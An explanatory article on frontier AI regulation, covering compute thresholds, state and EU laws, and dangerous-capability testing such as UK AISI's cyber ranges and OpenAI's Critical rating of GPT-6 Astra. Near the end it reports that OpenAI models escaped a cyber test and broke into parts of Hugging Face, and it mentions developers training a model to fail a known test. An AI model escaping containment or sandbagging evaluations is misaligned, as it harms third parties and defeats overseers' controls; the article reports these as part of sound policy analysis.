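# Compute thresholds, capability tests and the dispute over what frontier AI rules should target

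## What frontier AI rules can attach to

Frontier AI rules are laws and proposed laws about the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Which models qualify changes as new ones are released. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early case for regulating these models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread fast. The laws that followed attach mostly to the model itself, based on either the amount of computation used to train it or the abilities it shows in tests.

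The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cited in Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), object that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output does harm depends on the context. Other critics add that measuring models leaves out the institutions that use AI and the people it affects. Defenders answer that a government can find and check a few companies with very large computers, while many of those who misuse AI are foreign, anonymous or otherwise out of reach. They also see such rules as only one part of AI policy. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, placed frontier regulation within a broader portfolio and also wanted urgent action on the harms of existing systems.

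### From the chip to the job applicant

One company may train a large language model, a second may build it into software that ranks job applications, and an employer may then buy the software. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the path from chips to harm into seven stages, and a rule can apply at any of them.

Rules can attach first to the chips used to train AI. Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of these specialised processors, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the advanced ones, and a single company, ASML, supplies the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. Because there are so few firms, a government can restrict sales to particular countries, as the United States has done with varying strictness since late 2022. It can also require the owners of large computing clusters to report them, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110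 did until its repeal. But nobody can tell from the chips alone whether they will be used for a tool that ranks applicants, a weapons programme or a medical research project, since all of them run on the same chips.

If a developer rents its computing power instead of owning it, rules can attach to the cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google bill cloud customers by use, so they already measure the consumption a regulator would want to know about, and they can cut a customer off at once. Since January 2021, US administrations have tried to make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities.

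Data matters for a tool that ranks people because records of past decisions can carry prejudice into the model. Rules on data can require consent, as Illinois does for biometric data. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete whole models after egregious misuse of data.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which Sexton likens to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. Inference compute is the number of operations a finished model uses to answer queries or carry out tasks, and in this example it grows with every application the model ranks. Legal thresholds in California and the European Union count only training compute. California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose text AGORA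 reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts both the original training run and later rounds such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model).

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that a model will meet it. *Recital 112*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers can tell in advance whether a training run will meet the threshold because they allocate computing capacity well ahead.

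A rule can require that a model be tested for dangerous capabilities before release. Such a test might examine whether the model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The rule can leave testing to the developer or involve outsiders. Illinois SB 315 requires third-party evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and commitments. California only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

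During these months the developer may also use the model for its own projects. Lawyers call a developer's own use or testing of a model, before or after release, "internal use". California requires its largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU definition of a general-purpose model, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

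Once the developer releases the model, the hiring-software company can add an interface and a connection to the employer's files. The result is a system, which is the model plus whatever makes it usable. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are systems too. The European Commission reasons that the EU's rules for models and its rules for systems both apply to agents, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface. Sexton points out that a law covering only models does not cover the agent as a product.

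The company that trained the model is the developer, and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system built on the model. The statutes don't use these terms consistently. In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others, which the developer does at release, whereas the EU's deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority. EU law also calls the developer a provider and the hiring-software company a downstream provider.

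By the time an employer uses the system, a regulator knows what it is for. The regulator can limit bias in hiring and check the results, or require review by a recruiter who can overrule the ranking, though recruiters may simply approve whatever the software proposes. The US agency that enforces job discrimination law can do some of this under existing law. But somebody must monitor a great many separate uses, and the firms involved may lack the means or the incentive to help. Other harms pass through different businesses. A person who used the same model to plan a poisoning would still have to buy the chemicals, so Curl and Rozenshtein treat online marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks as a separate stage, where a rule could require sellers to verify the buyers of sensitive goods.

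The applicant may never have touched the software. Her legal options are mostly to complain or sue afterwards, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that heavy reliance on lawsuits may undercompensate people who cannot afford a lawyer or whose individual losses are too small to justify a case. They generally advise acting early in the chain against harms that anyone can recognise without knowing the circumstances, such as child sexual abuse material, and late in the chain against harms that depend on circumstances. They concede that the first kind is rare. A model that can discuss virology in detail, for example, might help someone make a weapon or speed up work on a vaccine.

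### What triggers a rule and what it demands

A trigger is the fact that brings a company under a rule, and a duty is what the company must then do. SB 53 has two triggers, each with its own duties.

| Trigger in SB 53 | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Training, or starting to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model at release, including its intended uses and any restrictions; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger; make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk |
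| The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the corporate group | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state summaries of assessments of internal use, by default every three months |

The rules in these two rows do not forbid a company to train or release a model of any size. Crossing the compute threshold is not an offence, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report an incident or follow its own framework.

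Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer may contest the resulting classification with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the classification stands, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

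Compute thresholds can also trigger much heavier duties. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used training compute, combined with a test of training cost, but it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences, under which a developer would need permission to release a frontier model and possibly to develop one. Complaints about compute thresholds may therefore concern the number itself or the duties attached to it. A company that finds a licence oppressive might not object to filing a report at the same threshold.

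### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm. Risk, as the EU's AI Act defines it, is the combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent is a hazard wherever it is, but the risk from the same model depends on who can access it. The risk is low if the weights stay on a secured computer that only a few vetted staff can use. It rises if the developer sells access to the public, even with filters and monitoring, and rises again if anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

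Dangerous-capability tests mainly give evidence of hazard. Training compute is less direct evidence, a rough sign that a model may have abilities that nobody has yet looked for. Anderljung and colleagues accepted this uncertainty by defining frontier models to include those that could have dangerous capabilities as well as those that do, because many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has them.

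Safety policies use two kinds of threshold that correspond to this distinction. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and a risk threshold is a level of likelihood and severity above which an activity is unacceptable. SB 53 draws on both ideas. It defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control. But the law lets each large developer set its own thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk.

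Under that definition, the software that ranks applicants poses no catastrophic risk, no matter how many people it wrongly rejects. EU law is broader. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes an AI system leading to a breach of the legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

### Four families of rule

Model-level rules depend on a property of the model, usually its training compute, as in the EU's presumption. Capability-based rules also concern the model, but they depend on what it can do, so somebody has to examine it first. Article 51 also includes a capability-based rule, which allows the European Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even when its training compute is below the threshold.

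Use-based rules depend on what the AI is used for. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, and it would matter little to the employer in the example whether the software contained a frontier model or a much smaller one. Entity-based rules depend on features of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. The $500 million revenue test in SB 53 is entity-based, although it applies only to companies that also meet the compute test. Statutes often combine types of rule in this way, so the labels describe single provisions better than whole laws.

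### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

CSIS, along with Curl and Rozenshtein, provides dates for most of the earlier steps. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) provides dates for most of the later federal ones.

- 1 November 2023: publication of President Biden's Executive Order 14110
- May 2024: Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, by leading AI companies
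- 17 May 2024: Colorado AI Act
- June 2024: EU AI Act
- September 2024: veto of California SB 1047
- 20 January 2025: repeal of Executive Order 14110 under President Trump
- 2 August 2025: start of the EU's classification rules for general-purpose models, the date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*
- 29 September 2025: California SB 53
- 11 December 2025: President Trump's Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws
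- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act
- 20 March 2026: White House legislative framework
- 14 May 2026: replacement of the Colorado Act, in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)
- 4 June 2026: draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the "Great American AI Act" in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)
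- By the end of June 2026: approval of Illinois SB 315
- 23 July 2026: introduction of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, by the same two representatives

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

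## The case for thresholds in training compute

Defenders of compute thresholds claim that counting training operations is the best available way to decide, early and with little effort, which few models deserve a closer look. They do not claim that a large training run proves a model dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the fullest statement of this view. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, reaches much the same conclusion.

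### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text that its developer has cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. A common estimate of the arithmetic involved is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes two, as the computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. Working backwards from the error to calculate how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

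Meta has published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024 for anyone to download. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. The model is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but falls outside California's definition of a frontier model.

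A second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, Llama's training would have taken 200,000 such chips a week, and more in practice, because chips rarely reach their rated speed. In a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, recommend that developers report both estimates. A wide gap between the two could be a sign of misreporting.

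There is still no agreed standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little, because the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, an error of 20 per cent equals about seven weeks of growth.

### Six advantages

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute tracks what a model can do, and they consider this its most important and most disputed advantage. Researchers have found that a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls in a fairly regular pattern as training compute rises, and they call such patterns scaling laws. A lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. People are also likely to use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures would do more harm.

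Particular abilities can emerge less smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers reply that such jumps result from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. But a right-or-wrong outcome is often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Defenders see these surprises as a reason to regulate by compute, since the regulator doesn't have to guess which ability will appear next.

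Compute is also easy to measure. Developers can calculate it as a single number from figures they already have, and that number means the same thing from year to year. Data quality has no comparable scale, and standard capability tests soon go out of date.

Heim and Koessler's third claim is that a developer cannot easily get under the threshold without making a worse model. A developer could train a model to fail a known test while keeping its other abilities, but cutting training compute generally makes a model less capable and less risky. This holds for a given design and training method. Better methods reach the same ability with fewer operations, which Heim and Koessler call natural progress rather than evasion, but the threshold can miss a dangerous model either way. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The Center for Data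 Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that the small model inherits much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Pistillo and colleagues add that companies might find creative ways to account for their compute, or move to data centres in places with weaker rules.

A fourth advantage is that developers know the size of a large training run before it starts, because they allocate computing capacity well in advance. They can therefore protect the model against theft from the first day of training. By contrast, they can't test its capabilities until there is something to test, or count its users until it is released. Erben and colleagues propose that developers send a first notice once they have allocated the computing capacity, typically three to four weeks before training begins, and fuller information when training ends.

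In principle, outsiders can also check a model's training compute more easily than its abilities, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

Finally, a high threshold affects few firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the chip time for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25. They concede that the hourly price they assumed was optimistic, and their estimates exclude staff and earlier experiments. A university or small startup would rarely spend that much on one run. But the threshold will have to rise as chips improve if it is to keep sparing small firms. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million would fall to about $10 million in six years. According to the Center for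 Data Innovation, the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Heim and Koessler found the alternatives to training compute less suited to a first look. Parameter count is easier to manipulate, because developers can prune a model by deleting parameters that contribute little. Effective compute would adjust the number of operations for improvements in training methods, so a run with a method twice as efficient would count double. But researchers don't agree on which measure of performance to base it on, and checking it could require access to trade secrets. An estimate of the risk itself would be ideal, but the technology is so new that there is little past data to base one on.

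### Why supporters call it a rough proxy

Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but all three correlations are imperfect. The last is especially loose because how much harm a capable model does depends partly on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis of the definitions in several laws and bills, warns that definitions built on nested proxies easily drift from their purpose.

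A specialised model's capabilities can be unrelated to its training compute. Pistillo and colleagues describe how researchers had MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed very little training compute compared with a frontier language model.

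President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tried to deal with this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. Few researchers have studied scaling laws for biological tools, and data quality matters more to their performance. These tools also use about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many developers. California's SB 53 leaves them out, however much compute they use, because it covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

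### A filter in two stages

Because compute is such a rough proxy, Heim and Koessler would use it only to choose which models to examine. They argue that a cruder measure should trigger duties that are cheaper and easier to reverse. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold would notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. It might also have to take a few precautions immediately, such as securing the model's weights. The test results would then determine which safeguards the law requires, and the developer could drop any precaution that proved unnecessary.

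Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does. EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks. A platform's size justifies the assessment but doesn't show that the platform is harmful.

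When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon afterwards, answered that governments need compute thresholds to find out which systems are risky. Without some filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities. That would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk, at a price that many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford. This is a strong argument against testing every model, but a weaker one against regulating the uses of models instead of the models themselves.

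The defenders concede much to those critics. Heim and Koessler say that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute. They want rules at the point of use against discrimination in hiring, education and public services, and copyright and privacy duties for all general-purpose models, including small ones. The piece in Transformer likewise calls compute thresholds poorly suited to addressing racial bias and nonconsensual sexual images.

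### Which operations to count

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, on a huge and varied body of data, before fine-tuning and any other training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, although they accepted that improvements made afterwards can have the same effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

They gave three reasons for leaving fine-tuning out of the count. First, the scaling laws behind the argument describe pre-training. Second, fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, setting aside one small robotics model. Adding 14 per cent to the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would bring it to about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, still between the European and Californian thresholds. Third, many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so a rule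 that counted their work would require constant recalculation and cover far more firms.

This advice takes later improvements into account. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators set the threshold with the finished product in mind, perhaps lowering it by a factor of about ten to allow for future techniques. The capability tests in the second stage would examine the improved model. They also expected such techniques to improve most models together, without letting a small model overtake several generations of larger ones. That would keep the ranking of models roughly correct, which is enough for a filter meant to pick out the leading ones.

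Legislators, however, included later training in all four compute thresholds now in law, and the EU's also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data. By 2025 Heim had moved in the same direction. Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They note that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on later training, and say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

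### The thresholds now in law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

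Illinois is phasing in SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The duty to publish a safety framework starts a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, as do the annual audits described in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

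| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (duties since 2 August 2025) | 10^25, as a presumption the developer can rebut | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | The European Commission |
| California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | All: report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days. Large developers: safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
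| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Close to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a duty to disclose ownership | The Legislature, which wrote the figure into the act |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028) | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | All: report critical incidents within 72 hours. Large developers: disclosure statements, safety framework and an annual independent audit | The General Assembly, which wrote the figure into the act |

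Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the 72-hour deadlines. Illinois also has the same 24-hour deadline for emergencies as California. New York also reduced its penalties when it brought its law closer to California's. Both maximum fines fell by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

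The European law comes closest to the two-stage design, because evidence of what a model can do may override the compute figure in either direction. The three state laws define a frontier model by compute alone, so a company cannot use test results to exempt its model, and a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not covered. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law.

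California's duties are light enough to suit a crude filter like a compute threshold. Most of them require a company to publish or report something, and large developers set their own capability thresholds for the second stage. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit of whether the developer complies with the act, but the state does not use the results to decide which models are safe to release.

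### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 threshold began as a stopgap. Executive Order 14110 described the models of concern by their capabilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or chemical weapons. It directed the Department of Commerce to turn that description into technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until the department did so, companies had to report on any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

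No model on the market had used that much compute. Pistillo and colleagues put 10^26 at roughly five times the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The threshold was meant for the next generation of models, which explains why it was higher than GPT-4's training compute but not why it was set at exactly 10^26. Other proposals at the time used 10^27. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for any of the current definitions. Erben and colleagues think the EU's drafters probably chose 10^25 to cover models as capable as the best then available, and it did include GPT-4.

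California borrowed the order's 10^26 threshold for SB 1047 before President Trump revoked the order. Two versions of the bill had different provisions to keep the fixed figure from becoming outdated. The May 2024 version also covered any model reasonably expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model had in 2024, which would have included newer models that needed less compute. The final version replaced that clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted large models that fell below that cost as prices dropped. New York's original act also had a $100 million cost test, and it covered distilled models. The 2026 amendments removed both provisions in favour of California's plain 10^26 threshold.

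By then, the training compute of frontier models had passed 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation names Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above that figure.

### Which way to move the threshold

Supporters agree that the threshold needs regular revision, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The right direction depends on what the threshold is for.

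Suppose a government wants to examine every model that is as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms improve models as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. The government would then have to halve its threshold every nine months. After three years, the threshold would be about 6 × 10^24, below the EU's present threshold. Many more firms would have to comply, including some with little money, and the regulator would have many more models to check.

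A government that mainly wants early warning of new abilities should raise the threshold as the largest models grow. Erben and colleagues would lift the EU's threshold to 10^26, aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and review the figure twice a year or tie it to the largest known training run. The piece in Transformer also favours a rising threshold, provided that tests of each new generation find nothing dangerous. Under this approach, a model can escape examination even though regulators would have examined one with the same abilities a few years earlier. Erben and colleagues accept this because they think older generations probably pose no systemic risk, and because regulators can properly examine only a limited number of models. Heim and Koessler add that society may or may not have learned by then to defend itself against what such models can do.

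The Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. California's Department of Technology must make annual recommendations, the first by 1 January 2027, but the Legislature must approve any change.

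## The case for testing models for dangerous capabilities

A regulator can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but somebody then has to find out what those models can do. Supporters of dangerous-capability tests claim that a test can show, while the developer still controls who has access to a model, whether it can do something that would make severe harm easier. They don't claim that the test measures how much harm the model will cause.

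### From a feared harm to a release decision

Testers begin by describing a route to severe harm in enough detail to check parts of it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this description a risk model. In one cybersecurity example, a criminal gets into a company's network with a stolen password, and an AI model then takes over the rest of the network without further human help. Many developers do this step poorly, and they can't test for routes they haven't thought of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

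Testers cannot let a model attack a real company, so they choose tasks that stand in for the attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) at first adapted public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI and poorly represented the monitoring an attacker has to get past. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks whose flaws form a chain, so an attacker has to exploit one to reach the next.

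One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take humans 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can get in, for example by stealing a password.

The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail only because it lacked a tool or ran out of time. AISI directed the models to attack and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It also ran each of the leading models ten times, because a model that fails once may succeed on another try.

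In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10 in an earlier AISI evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

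Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on this range could be luck. The newer version probably was better, though, because it also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one had failed to complete it.

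A single success shows that a model can complete the attack, and an attacker can try again after a failure. If the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and failed attempts do not alert the victim, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent.

The next step is to compare the result with a threshold set beforehand. A company that chose its threshold after seeing the results would be tempted to find them acceptable. Developers usually describe their capability thresholds in words, not test scores, so the comparison takes judgement. For example, OpenAI's highest threshold in cybersecurity concerns attacks on hardened (well-protected) systems. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even ten successes in ten attempts would not have shown that a model had crossed that threshold.

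If the model is below the threshold, the developer can go ahead. Otherwise, it applies the safeguards its safety framework prescribes for that threshold, or withholds the model until it can. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, but the companies could define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other measures.

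### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argue that compute, capability and risk thresholds cannot replace one another, because each has a different purpose.

| Threshold | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The EU's 10^25 training operations | To choose which models need closer scrutiny and early precautions, such as protecting the weights |
| Capability | OpenAI's threshold for autonomous attacks on hardened systems | To trigger stronger safeguards, or a pause |
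| Risk | In the UK nuclear industry, a 1 in 10,000 chance per plant per year that a member of the public dies | To state how much risk is acceptable, and so help decide where capability thresholds belong |

In principle, a risk threshold is the best basis for a decision. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. But the usefulness of a risk threshold depends on how well a company can estimate the risk it compares with that threshold.

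AI developers would need to know a lot to estimate the risk of a biological attack. Koessler and colleagues divide such an attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose a group has an even chance of succeeding at each stage. Its chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. If a model made success at one stage certain, that chance would double to about 6 per cent. A test could provide evidence that the model helps at that stage, but it could not show whether the other four probabilities were right or how many groups would try. Governments hold intelligence about potential attackers, while developers know what their models can do and how people use them, so neither has all the information needed for the estimate.

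Developers use capability thresholds, even though risk is what matters, because capability test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

Koessler and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of setting capability thresholds without considering likelihood. In 2024 companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. A threshold set this way may be too strict if, for instance, no malicious person can get access to the model. Thresholds in different fields may also tolerate very different amounts of risk. A company could then spend heavily on preventing an unlikely danger from persuasion while doing too little about a more likely one from autonomous agents.

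The paper's solution is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to estimate the level of capability at which a model would exceed that risk. Because these estimates are so uncertain, they would inform the capability threshold without dictating it. The company would then base its decisions about actual models mainly on the capability threshold. The paper leaves the acceptable level of risk open, though it considers regulators the most legitimate people to choose it.

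### What the thresholds changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capability. Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* describes High as the level at which AI could make existing threats worse, and Critical as the level at which it could create entirely new ways to cause serious harm. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

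OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By August it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them, without human intervention. The flaws must be zero-days, which the makers of the software don't yet know about.
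- It can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer once the browser had opened a web page. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

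The finding led OpenAI to tighten its internal controls on the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything it does and an alignment evaluation it must pass before staff can use it. For outside users, OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring are meant to catch some of the requests Astra does not refuse. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

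OpenAI's caution came partly from the threshold and partly from an incident in July, when OpenAI models other than Astra escaped from a cyber test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Afterwards OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical, with conditions imposed because of that finding.

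Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also links capabilities to safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Under a policy of this kind, that finding calls for the safeguards for the lower threshold but not the stronger ones for the higher threshold.

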